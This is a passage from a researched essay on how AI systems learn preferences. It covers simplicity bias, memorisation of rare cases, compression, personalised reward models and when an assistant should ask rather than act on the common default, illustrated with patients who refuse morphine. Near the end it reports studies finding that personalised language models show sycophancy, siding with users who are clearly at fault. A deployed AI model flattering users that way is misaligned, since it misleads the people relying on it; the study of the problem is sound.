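$$N = \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the harder pattern}}{\text{bits it saves per example}}$$

Marty and colleagues estimated both quantities and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the code switches all at once.

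Marty and colleagues estimated a pattern's description length by adding up a network's excess prediction error while it learned the pattern. By this measure, a pattern is simple if the network learns it from few examples, which depends on what the network already knows. They suggest that pretraining makes complex patterns easier to learn. This should help most with well-documented preferences, such as a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood transfusions.

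More data didn't always help. Some images also carried watermarks that revealed their source. With enough examples, the networks learned to use the watermarks and relied less on shape, although the watermarks would be useless on images from a new source.

### Simple by whose measure?

The preference for simplicity also depends on how engineers build the network. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trace much of it to the activation function, a small formula that each unit applies to its input. They measure complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls as one training example gradually turns into another. Replacing the standard activation function with one learned for the task hardly improved image classification. But on 16 tabular datasets, where standard networks often did worse than decision trees, the learned activation function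 closed the gap, and the better networks had learned more complex functions.

Teney and colleagues' explanation is that in a table, a small change in one entry can require a completely different answer. In hospital records, for example, changing only the entry for religion can reverse the right decision about a blood transfusion, and a network that prefers smooth functions may be slow to learn this.

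Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, accept that training may favour certain networks, but they deny that calling these networks simple explains why they do well on new data. The classical theorems show that a model's accuracy on the training data is a good guide to its accuracy on new data if the model comes from a class that is not too flexible. The models in such a class don't need to have short descriptions, and a class with a short description can still be too flexible. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, but they can separate any number of suitably placed points in every possible way.

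Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of a single network with its accuracy on new cases. They also point out that simplicity depends on the encoding, as it does for descriptions of what humans want. Their objection seems right, so the evidence that networks favour simple functions gives no assurance that the function a network picks for an unseen patient is correct.

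### Why a single example can be worth memorising

If rare cases are numerous, a learner that ignores them can't be accurate. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models a population as a mixture of many groups, most of them rare. A learner memorises an example if it gets that example right only because the example was in its training data.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of patients want the common default. Another 10% belong to 100 small groups, each containing one patient in 1,000. The last 10% belong to 10,000 tiny groups, each containing one patient in 100,000. Each group has its own preference, which the learner can't guess from the other groups but can learn from one example.

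In a sample of 1,000 patients, about 136 will be the only one from their group. About 37 of these come from the small groups, so the learner will see more patients like them. The other 99 come from the tiny groups, so it almost certainly won't see more like them. With only one example from each group, the learner can't tell the small groups from the tiny ones. Its best policy is to memorise all 136, because the 37 will help with later patients and the other 99 do no harm.

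| | Memorises single examples | Ignores single examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for all patients | 86.4% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy for patients in the small groups | 63% | 26% |

Ignoring the single examples reduces overall accuracy by less than four percentage points, but it reduces accuracy for the small groups by 37.

Feldman proves the general result

$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{single examples not learned}$$

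Here τ₁ is the expected share of the population that belongs to a group, given that the sample contains exactly one member of it. In the hospital example τ₁ is about 0.00028, and multiplying it by 136 gives the loss of 3.8 points. Feldman's own example has 50,000 data points and 50,000 groups, and the frequency of the *i*-th largest group is proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the data points are then the only member of their group in the sample, and failing to learn them adds about 7 percentage points to the error.

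Feldman's argument requires the observed label to be probably correct. That is a reasonable assumption for a photograph of a bird, but less so for one choice by one patient. In the earlier model of 1,000 patients, one refusal left the odds that the patient preferred alertness at only 9 to 1,000, so a learner with that prior would be right not to infer an unusual preference from it. Georgette Malette's signed card refusing blood was much more reliable, and the argument applies well to evidence of that kind.

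Memorising an example also has to improve predictions about other members of the same group, a condition Feldman calls coupling. This probably holds for two photographs of the same rare bird. For preferences, it depends on whether the input shows that two people belong to the same group.

The theory predicts that privacy training will harm rare groups. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the model, so a lone exception can barely affect it. Feldman cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers in which private training lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%. In other image experiments, the examples that private models got wrong were mostly outliers or atypical cases, and accuracy fell more for less well represented groups.

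*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that memorising many wrong labels can reduce accuracy, and that it is unclear how far the proofs extend to more typical datasets.

### What compression removes

Developers often compress a trained network to make it cheaper to run. Pruning deletes some of its weights or larger parts, and quantisation stores its numbers less precisely. If compression limits memorisation, Feldman's argument suggests that accuracy should fall most for rare groups.

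Early work on images seemed to support this. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found that networks with very different numbers of weights had similar overall accuracy but behaved very differently on a narrow subset of examples. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) report that later work by Hooker's group and others found that pruning and quantisation consistently increased errors on underrepresented groups. But they also cite some studies in which moderate quantisation made language models fairer.

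Wu and colleagues' own results go against the simple prediction. They applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested the models on popular and obscure facts. Before compression, the models were about 30 percentage points more accurate on popular facts. Compressed models were usually still more accurate on popular facts, but they lost a larger share of their accuracy on those than on obscure ones. Under one type of pruning, the share of accuracy that the models kept was 23 to 40 percentage points higher for obscure facts than for all facts together. The pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

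This is evidence against the idea that compression always deletes the rarest material first. But it may not carry over to preferences, because an unusual preference contradicts the common default, whereas an obscure fact usually doesn't contradict any common one. A model may also get some obscure facts right by guessing, such as a person's nationality from their surname, and these guesses might survive compression. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small, heavily quantised models lost rare knowledge, though they still wrote rare words that they could no longer define.

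The finding that averages can hide differences between groups has held up better. Wu and colleagues tested whether models relied on gender stereotypes to work out whom a pronoun referred to. After one kind of quantisation, the preference for the stereotypical answer rose by about 6 percentage points for men and fell by about 4 for women, so the average hardly changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a study of 50 quantised models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Average bias scores changed by less than 2%, which hid differences of up to 18.6% between demographic groups. Answers a model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as those it had been confident about.

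Fairness scores can also improve when a model becomes less capable. *UniComp* (2026) instructed models to choose between social groups and found that some pruned models complied less often, probably because pruning had damaged their ability to follow instructions. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of older models in which distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) greatly reduced bias but also made the models less effective.

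### Room for every exception

When a large network fails to learn exceptions, the cause is probably not a lack of storage space. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones, so that there was no pattern to learn, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Feldman notes that a standard network trained on about a million randomly labelled photographs in 1,000 categories got only 9% of its training examples wrong, although its predictions for new images were no better than chance. A network that can memorise that many random labels can also store the preferences of 50 patients who want to stay alert.

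Reward models memorise a lot too. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, says that its reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second pass through the same data. The developers therefore trained them with a single pass through about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, relabelled by a group of other reward models, and then on about 350,000 better ones. This may have improved average accuracy, but it could easily have made the models worse at predicting what unusual people prefer. A single pass gives the network less chance to learn a lone exception, and relabelling could replace an odd but sincere judgement with the one that other models predict. *Command A* doesn't report whether either happened.

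*PAFO* (2026) also suggests that the problem isn't a lack of model capacity. It reports that training a pooled reward model further on a minority's data makes it capture that minority's preferences better. This extra training requires knowing who belongs to the minority.

### Tests on preference data

Most of the evidence above comes from small yes-or-no functions, images, factual questions and tests for stereotypes, so applying it to human wants is an extrapolation. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) reports the most direct test on preference data. The study used two datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. For each dataset, the researchers trained the same reward model separately on 25 random subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from five, so they could compare how well the model predicted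 a person's choice with and without that pair in its training data.

The models learned most pairs, including many that broke their usual rules. For example, after training on a pair in which someone preferred a one-word answer or a refusal to a long, helpful reply, the models often got that preference right. When the same pair was left out of training, they tended to favour the longer or more compliant reply. This fits Mingard and colleagues' analysis, which suggests that a network can store exceptions and still apply a simple rule to everything else.

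However, the models didn't use their capacity where it would have helped most. They were best at memorising pairs where the person strongly preferred one reply, although these were already easy. They did only moderately well on some politically charged pairs, even after training on them. Verhoeven and colleagues tentatively attribute this to users disagreeing about which reply is better, a problem that more capacity would not solve in a pooled model.

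In the larger dataset, the models were also much worse at predicting unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. This is the study's closest evidence about a minority, but it is hard to interpret because nearly all these people came from a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the result. The models may have learned something about how the researchers collected the data, much as Marty and colleagues' networks learned the watermarks.

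The reward models had about a billion parameters, though a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The results are correlations, and Verhoeven and colleagues didn't sort people by how unusual their preferences were. They also didn't prune a reward model or train one privately to see who lost most, so Feldman's prediction about rare groups is still an extrapolation here.

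Feldman's coupling condition suggests why memorising exceptional preferences may do little for the people who hold them. A pooled reward model has no record of who is judging, so whatever it memorises about a patient's refusal of morphine is tied to the words of that conversation. It could reproduce her refusal there, but favour morphine when she asks about her pain in different words.

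## Can a description be short and still fit each person?

An AI could follow the rule "help each person get what that person wants", which mentions no particular want and so needs no list of exceptions. The rule stays the same length whether the patient wants relief, a clear head or a saucer of mud, and however many people have unusual wants. This is probably the best reply to the worry about simplicity, because it shows that a very short description of what an AI should do for people need not favour the majority.

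A short rule can also pick out very complicated preferences. Armstrong's example is an agent that runs on readable code. A small scanning program searches the code for one part that turns the agent's history into a number and a second part that uses the first to choose actions. It also checks that the agent always acts by running the second part on the first. If the code meets these conditions, the scanner reports the first part as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it reports a reward of zero for everything. No scanner can check every possible program, but this one can check many. The reward functions it finds may be far longer than the scanner itself.

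So a normative assumption can be much shorter than the wants it singles out. The scanner also treats typical and atypical agents alike, because it reads each agent's wants directly. But it would return zero if run on a human brain, which has no such labelled parts. Armstrong hopes for a more complicated version that works on humans, and sees no reason in principle why it must be as complicated as the wants themselves.

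### The prior comes back

Without a scanner like that, an AI has to infer what each person wants. Suppose two AIs each care for the 1,000 patients of the earlier example. The first AI's goal is "relieve pain" and the second's is "give each patient what she wants". When a new patient arrives unconscious, the second AI's best guess is that she wants relief, so both AIs sedate her. The second AI's goal no longer needs to list exceptions, but its beliefs still do, and naming her as an exception there takes the same 10 bits as before.

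The rule still makes a difference once she wakes up. After four net refusals, the second AI concludes that she prefers alertness and stops offering morphine. The first AI could reach the same conclusion and keep offering morphine, because its goal doesn't depend on what she prefers. Evidence about the patient can overturn an AI's guess that she shares the common preference, but it can't change a goal that has the common preference built in.

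### A few numbers per person

A personalised reward model applies the rule by making its output depend on whose preferences it is predicting. The obvious design is a separate model for each person, but *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) found that this performed poorly, because it can't use what people have in common. Most methods therefore share nearly everything and keep a small part for each person. In the low-rank form, person *n*'s reward for reply *y* to request *x* is

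$$r_n(x,y) = w_{n1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{nK}\,\phi_K(x,y)$$

The K components φ are the same for everyone, and the weights *w* record how much person *n* cares about each one.

Suppose one component measures how much relief a reply offers and another how much alertness it preserves. Reply A scores 4 for relief and 1 for alertness, and reply B scores 2 and 3. For a patient who weights relief at 1 and alertness at 0.5, A has a reward of 4.5 and B has 3.5. For a patient with the opposite weights, A has a reward of 3 and B has 4. The first patient therefore prefers A and the second prefers B, even though the same two components describe both patients.

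*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) points out that adding a new person then means estimating only K weights instead of training a whole reward model. An unusual set of weights also takes no more numbers to store than a common one. But an answer to a two-way question carries at most 1 bit, so ten answers can't determine 32 weights with any precision. The rest of the information has to come from elsewhere, for example from shrinking the estimates towards the population's average weights.

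### Users who like adverbs

Barreto and colleagues call the shared components reward features. To test the idea, they simulated users choosing between replies in about 61,000 pairs. Each user liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and picked the reply with the higher total. The possible combinations of likes and dislikes give 8,192 different users. The researchers didn't give the model the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own components from the users' choices.

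The researchers then tried the model on 500 new users. Given ten of a user's choices, it predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Since specifying one of these users takes 13 bits, ten choices could not have identified anyone completely. Accuracy was higher with 30 choices, and with enough components it kept rising slightly after that.

Refitting the last layer of a pooled reward model to the same ten choices did not improve its performance. This is probably because adverbs have no effect on the pooled reward when as many users like them as dislike them, so training doesn't push the model to represent them. If so, a developer can't pool everyone's feedback first and personalise the result later. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the ten choices in their prompt.

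Barreto and colleagues also derive a limit on the error. Part of this limit depends only on how many people gave feedback, so it would remain even if each person made unlimited comparisons. For a fixed number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when as many people as possible contribute. The number of people matters for rare wants because a developer who recruits 100 people will probably not include anyone with a want that one person in 1,000 has.

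The test was easier in one respect because the invented users' tastes were weighted sums, as the method assumes. In a more realistic test, existing reward models stood in for users, and the researchers held out one at a time. With 50 choices from the held-out "user", reward features matched or clearly beat the pooled model in most cases. But each stand-in was itself a pooled model of many people's judgements, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would treat a single unusual person.

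### A stray pair of brackets

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same design in *LoRe* and reported large gains, including on data from real people. They learned the components from one set of users, then fitted only the weights for new users.

| Data | New users | Choices seen per new user | Pooled model | Low-rank model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated users, each close to one of ten reward models | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
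| Reddit summaries | 20 annotators | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 643 people, drawn from a study in 75 countries | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The gain on Reddit summaries shrank to 2.4 percentage points when each of the original users supplied 150 choices instead of 100. The PRISM result was the most impressive, since four choices provide very little information.

It now looks unreliable. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), including Freedman, found a bug in the released code. The code stored the chosen reply as ordinary text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen reply by its lack of brackets. In their runs, fixing the bug reduced accuracy on new choices from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model the method started from. They report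 that, according to correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the bug had affected the published accuracies. They didn't retest the Reddit or PersonalLLM results.

Eldagla and colleagues then tried their own version, which splits each person's weights into a population average and a personal deviation, and penalises large deviations. They fitted it to 200 people in Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice, with a median of 225 choices per person. It was about three percentage points more accurate than the starting model. But setting every personal deviation to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the gain came from a better estimate of the average.

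They looked for a personal effect in several other ways. Removing the penalty on deviations didn't help, and neither did restricting the test to people with at least 250 choices. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights to five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the average, and fitting them to 50 choices did no better than the average. They found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

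Two checks make it less likely that the result arose because the method can't detect individual preferences. In the first, with 60 simulated people who often had opposite tastes, a person's own weights were 40 points more accurate than someone else's. The second added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with half the people on each side, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can find strong personal preferences of this kind, but it could still miss weaker ones, or ones that the starting model's representation of replies does not capture in a simple way.

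The null result also fits what Ahn and colleagues found in repeated surveys, where most of the stable differences between people were specific to particular questions. If someone's taste in one kind of reply does little to predict their taste in another, a few shared components won't help much. People may then differ a great deal even though personal weights add nothing.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reports more favourable results, with gains of 10–15% over a pooled model on a standard measure of how well a model ranks replies, using fewer than ten answers per user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites a study in which models without personalisation often did as well or better. Results without the kind of checks Eldagla and colleagues ran deserve some caution, because the bug made one method look so good.

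### Codes and prototypes

Variational preference learning personalises a reward model without using a weighted sum. A network turns a person's earlier choices into a short code, and the reward model takes the code and the reply as input. Training adds some noise to the code, so the model has to give sensible rewards for codes close to those from training. On one dataset, Barreto and colleagues found almost no difference between reported results for this method (61.5%) and reward features (61.6%) for people already in the training data.

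Mixture methods place each person between several prototypes. *P-GenRM* (2026) combines prototypes with a language model that reads a person's earlier choices. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' replies, its accuracy was 60% with one earlier choice, 73% with three and no higher with four. Adding 50 prototypes raised accuracy by only 1.6 points on this data and 2.2 points on the PRISM dataset. Most of the benefit seems to come from the person's own choices rather than their resemblance to a prototype.

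Making the model larger doesn't reliably help. In all three topic areas of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a reward model with 20 billion parameters was less accurate about users' individual preferences than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. On society and culture, the larger model scored 67% and the smaller one 75%.

### Wants that no weights can express

A low-rank model can represent only rewards that are weighted sums of its components. The set of these sums is called the span, and no choice of weights can express a want outside it.

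Suppose a patient gets four offers of strong relief a day. She refuses the three daytime offers so that she can write letters, and accepts the one at night so that she can sleep. If the shared components measure only relief and alertness, and not the time of day, the model can do no better than predict a 75% chance of refusal at every offer. Even after a year and 1,460 choices, its prediction would be the same. An AI that acted on the choice the model predicts is most likely would withhold relief every night.

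An ordinary simplicity prior would have learned better. Suppose "refuses by day and accepts at night" takes 40 bits to describe. By Orseau and colleagues' guarantee, a prior weight of 2^(−40) costs the learner at most 40 bits in total. The two-component model loses

$$-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

on every choice, indefinitely. Its loss passes 40 bits after 50 choices, on the thirteenth day. (The patient and the figures are invented.) A probability of one in a trillion is tiny, but evidence can multiply it, while no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero.

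In practice the components are outputs of neural networks that read the whole request, so one of them could depend on the time of day. But training will produce such a component only if enough people's choices depend on the time. Kang proves a result of this kind for a system that keeps learning from a fixed group of users. If the users' weights together cover every direction that could change someone's best reply, a simple learner's total shortfall from the best replies stays below a fixed bound. If they don't, the shortfall grows at least logarithmically for every learner in a natural class. The condition applies to the users as a group, so one person can't satisfy it by making more choices.

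Restrictions on the weights narrow the range further. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. With a single component, everyone then ranks all replies in the same order. Eldagla and colleagues tested such a model on the simulated people with opposite tastes. It predicted 51% of choices, no better than chance, but 89% when negative weights were allowed. With two components, the restricted model did as well, because the second component can be the reverse of the first.

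Roboticists encountered this problem earlier. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) notes that even a robot that keeps track of its uncertainty fails if the person's goal isn't among its hypotheses, because it compares the hypotheses with one another without testing whether any of them is right. The paper proposes that the robot measure how well its best hypothesis explains a person's correction, and learn less from corrections that no hypothesis explains well.

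Learning less makes sense when someone bumps the robot's arm by accident. But when a person wants something unusual, learning less keeps the robot closer to its earlier assumption, which may be the common default. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) says that a robot should ideally identify and add the missing feature, but that a single correction is compatible with too many possible features. The letter-writing patient provides much more than one correction. All the model's errors about her occur at night, so after a few weeks a system that looked for patterns in its errors could find the missing feature.

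A developer could also reserve a little prior probability for wants outside the span and weight each one according to its description length. The patient's routine would then carry a 40-bit penalty, which evidence from her choices could eventually outweigh.

### How many dimensions do human wants have?

If a few dimensions captured nearly everything people care about, wants outside the span would be rare. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) present evidence that a few dimensions do, in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*. They gave GPT-4o about 18,000 choices from Chatbot Arena and had it propose reasons for each. After merging duplicates, they had 4,469 distinct preferences, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. 21 of these categories covered over 89% of the preferences.

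Vodrahalli and colleagues kept only the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data and discarded the other 209. Their method would have removed a preference held by one person in 1,000, however much it mattered to that person. The most common categories were clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, which describe what people want from a chatbot's answer and have little to do with how they want to live or die. Other people's choices were also explained by 50 people, who picked "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. That is a low rate for a summary of the dataset, but any unusual wants would be in that 8%.

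*From Weights to Words* (2026) similarly finds that a small set of named dimensions explains a large fraction of the variance that the best set of the same size would explain. But variance is a poor measure of how well a model treats exceptions. Suppose half of all people have one preference and one person in 1,000 has another. If we record each preference as 1 for people who have it and 0 for others, the variances are 0.25 and about 0.001. A method that keeps the dimensions with the most variance would score the common preference about 250 times higher than the rare one, even if both were equally strong in the people who hold them.

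*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* makes the bolder claim that AI can learn human values only because evolution shaped motivation through a few channels. It relies on a formula from Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many demonstrations a machine needs to learn a person's goal. Over a long time horizon, the formula gives about 20 billion demonstrations for 1,000 dimensions and about 200 times fewer for ten.

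That would still be around 100 million demonstrations, more than anyone could provide in a lifetime. The formula also gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, not the minimum, so it can't show that high-dimensional values are impossible to learn. The author is confident in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers, and proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, the benefit of asking someone more questions should drop off after about 150 comparisons.

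A commenter objected that something can have few dimensions and still need a long description. A language model might represent "elephant" with a single direction among its internal numbers, but you couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number. The direction represents elephants only because the rest of the model already contains a lot of information about them. The same is true of a direction that represents goodness. Another commenter replied that the description can't be arbitrarily long, because some models that represent goodness reasonably well fit into 8 gigabytes, along with everything else they have learned.

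The objection seems right, and it separates two parts of the description's length. The system has to describe each component once, which may take a very large number of bits, and then each person adds only a few weights. An unusual want therefore adds few bits if the component for it already exists. A language model that has read about Jehovah's Witnesses could represent Georgette Malette's refusal of blood with one large weight, though the full explanation of her faith would fill many pages. A widower who wants his garden to stay exactly as his wife left it may need a component that no one else uses.

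### Working out one want from another

People can often predict what a stranger wants without data on that want. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, despite never having met him. The cousin presumably wants to stay healthy, and a scorpion would threaten that. De Font-Reaulx argues that population statistics can work well for music recommendations but are inadequate when a situation is very personal or has never happened before.

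The proposal is to infer some of a person's values from others. An outcome *o* has some value in itself, r(o), plus whatever it adds by making other valued outcomes more or less likely. In a slightly rearranged form, the formula is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \big[V(x_i) - V(\text{not } x_i)\big]\,\big[P(x_i \mid o) - P(x_i \mid \text{not } o)\big]$$

where the probabilities are the person's own beliefs. Someone who thinks that a vaccine greatly reduces their risk of flu will value the vaccine highly. Someone who believes they are immune to flu will not, even if both dislike flu equally.

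This could make Freud's wish much easier to describe. Suppose being able to think clearly is worth 10 to him, strong sedation is worth 4 for the relief it brings, and an aspirin is worth 1. (The numbers and the application to Freud are not de Font-Reaulx's.)

| Choice | Value of relief | Chance of clear thought without and with the drug | Effect on thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedation while he can still work | +4 | 70%, 10% | −6 | −2 |
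| An aspirin | +1 | 70%, 68% | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Sedation two days before his death | +4 | 5%, 0% | −0.5 | +3.5 |

Freud refuses sedation, accepts the occasional aspirin, and asks for sedation at the end, all because of the same few values. In the earlier example, his goal took 30 extra bits to describe because the description had to list its conditions. Here the conditions follow from how much he values thinking, together with facts about drugs and cancer that the AI would need anyway. For David Lewis's perverse desire, to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, the description must still list the exception, because nothing else the person wants explains it.

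So the complexity penalty may be much smaller for wants that make sense given a person's other wants. But the approach still needs a starting point, and the prediction about Macron's cousin again uses the common default, that he values his health as most people do. The same reasoning could go badly wrong for Malette, because an AI that didn't know of her faith would infer from her wish to live that she wanted a transfusion.

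A chain of wants can also depend on a false belief. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if that person wants to smoke only because they wrongly think it is nearly harmless. The patient who refuses morphine because she has an exaggerated fear of addiction raises the same question. The formula still helps locate the disagreement, since it separates what she values from what she believes.

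### Too much about the user

Giving an AI more information about a person can also make its answers worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models a profile of the user, memories of earlier conversations, both, or neither. The profile listed ten attributes, including age, health and economic status. The models did worse on three measures when they had personal information than when they had none.

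| Problem | Example | Average worsening |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personalisation | Mentioning the user's illness in answer to a maths question | 45.9% |
| Preference narrowing | Leaving out useful options that don't match the profile | 41.7% |
| Sycophancy | Taking the user's side when the user is clearly at fault | 61.7% |

Preference narrowing matters most for atypical people, because it can replace the default for everyone with a default for a smaller group. Wang and colleagues put 100 requests for advice to each model on behalf of 50 personas, and checked whether the options the models left out depended on traits such as gender or age. A hospice chatbot with this fault might learn that a patient is 84 and religious, stop mentioning choices that such patients seldom make, and so give her an answer that fits her even less well than the general one.

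The sycophancy figure is harder to interpret because part of the score reflects how much closer the personalised answer is to the user's preferences than a general answer, which is often the purpose of personalisation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, address this by counting agreement as a fault only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages written for simulated users. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points.

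A conversation with a different simulated user also raised the rate, while a long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. Some of the effect therefore comes from personal material of any kind, not from information about this user. That part has no offsetting benefit, because someone else's conversation doesn't help the model work out what this user wants.

The difference between the two kinds of agreement could matter a great deal to a patient who refuses morphine. If she writes that she would rather be in pain than confused, a good assistant should accept that and help her plan for it. But if she writes that one dose will make her an addict, it should correct her and then find out whether she still wants to refuse.

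## When should an AI act on the common preference?

Suppose a patient who can no longer speak is in pain, and an AI system puts the probability that she wants heavy sedation at 80%. Suppose also that heavy sedation would do 30 units of harm if she wanted to stay lucid, and a lighter dose would do 5 units if she wanted full relief. The expected harm is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units for heavy sedation and 0.8 × 5 = 4 units for the lighter dose, so the AI should choose the lighter dose even though she probably wants heavy sedation.

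These harm figures are invented, and someone who gave more weight to pain could reach the opposite answer. If the lighter dose does 10 units of harm to a patient who wanted full relief, its expected harm is 8, and sedation is better. Probabilities are enough to predict what a patient wants, but choosing how to act also requires judging how bad each mistake would be, and a survey of what most people want doesn't provide that judgment.

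### The price of a question

If the patient can speak, the AI can also ask. Suppose the common default is right about her with probability 0.95, acting wrongly costs 20, and asking costs 0.5 in time and trouble. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1.0. If she answers accurately and the AI does as she says, asking costs only 0.5, so it should ask. In general, asking is better when

$$(1-p) \times L > c$$

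where p is the probability that the default is right, L is the cost of a wrong act and c is the cost of asking. At these costs, the AI should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure.

| Decision | Default is right | Cost of a wrong act | Cost of asking | Expected loss from acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy sedation | 95% | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Ask |
| Milk in her tea | 95% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | Act |
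| A drug that wears off in an hour | 95% | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Act |
| Heavy sedation, when asking means waking her | 95% | 20 | 3 | 1.0 | Act |
| Switching off a ventilator | 99.9% | 2,000 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Ask |

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the general version of this rule in *Value of Information*. The value of a question is the expected result of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best action now. The AI should ask if that value exceeds the burden on the user. A common alternative is to ask whenever confidence falls below some threshold, but a threshold ignores the stakes. A system that asked only when it was less than 90% sure would act without asking in every row of the table, including the last. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches on a mix of guessing games, in which a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correctly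 guessed animal. When the burden of each question was small, their method scored 14.14, and the best threshold they tried scored 11.49.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let the AI consider that a user may correct it after it acts. If corrections are easy, acting and waiting for a complaint is often as good as asking first. An AI can do this when adding milk to tea, but not when heavily sedating a patient, because a sedated patient can't complain.

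On a set of household tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. This is a bad sign for people with unusual preferences, because more reasoning may improve a guess about patients in general but can't supply a fact that only this patient knows.

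How much a question burdens a person also depends on what else they have to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one human, as several systems on a ward might share one nurse. An agent can search the records before it asks, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a patient's wishes are on file, and each search finds a filed document half the time. By their formula, the first search has a 15% chance of success. If it fails, the second has an 8.8% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 4.8% chance. The agent can also send its question early, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

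In simulations, Wang and colleagues' policy had an average cost 18–31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. But their agents never guess, because they can't finish a task until they get the missing fact from a search or a human. The policy therefore helps an AI choose when to ask once it has decided that it needs to know, but whether a guess is good enough still depends on the stakes.

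All these methods depend on the accuracy of the AI's probabilities. If the default is right for 95% of patients but the AI believes the figure is 99%, it calculates an expected loss of 0.2 and sedates without asking. Language models were overconfident in this way when researchers asked them to guess travellers' preferences.

### Questions the AI never asks

An AI that applies the rule to one occasion at a time will ask too rarely. Suppose the default is right with probability 0.98. Acting has an expected loss of 0.4, which is less than the loss of 0.5 from asking, so the AI acts. It learns nothing about the patient, so it makes the same choice next time. Over ten occasions, acting loses 4.0 on average, whereas asking once and remembering the answer would lose 0.5. The losses from acting all fall on the 2% of patients for whom the default is wrong, and the AI repeats the same mistake ten times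 with each of them.

An AI that doesn't ask can also misjudge what patients in general want. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients want to stay alert, the AI sedates all 1,000 in the evening, and only ten complain the next day. If it counts silence as agreement, it will conclude that 99% of patients want sedation. The expected loss from acting on the default then appears to be 0.2, so the AI has no reason to ask the next patient either.

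Very rare wants are a harder problem because, even by a careful calculation, asking about each one isn't worthwhile. If one person in 1,000 has an unusual want and ignoring it does 20 units of harm, asking about it prevents only 0.02 units on average. But a patient might have any of a hundred such wants. One open question, such as "Is there anything most patients want that you don't?", covers them all and could prevent up to 2.0 units. It would be worth asking even if people remembered to mention only half of their unusual wants.

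### Reasons to lean on the default

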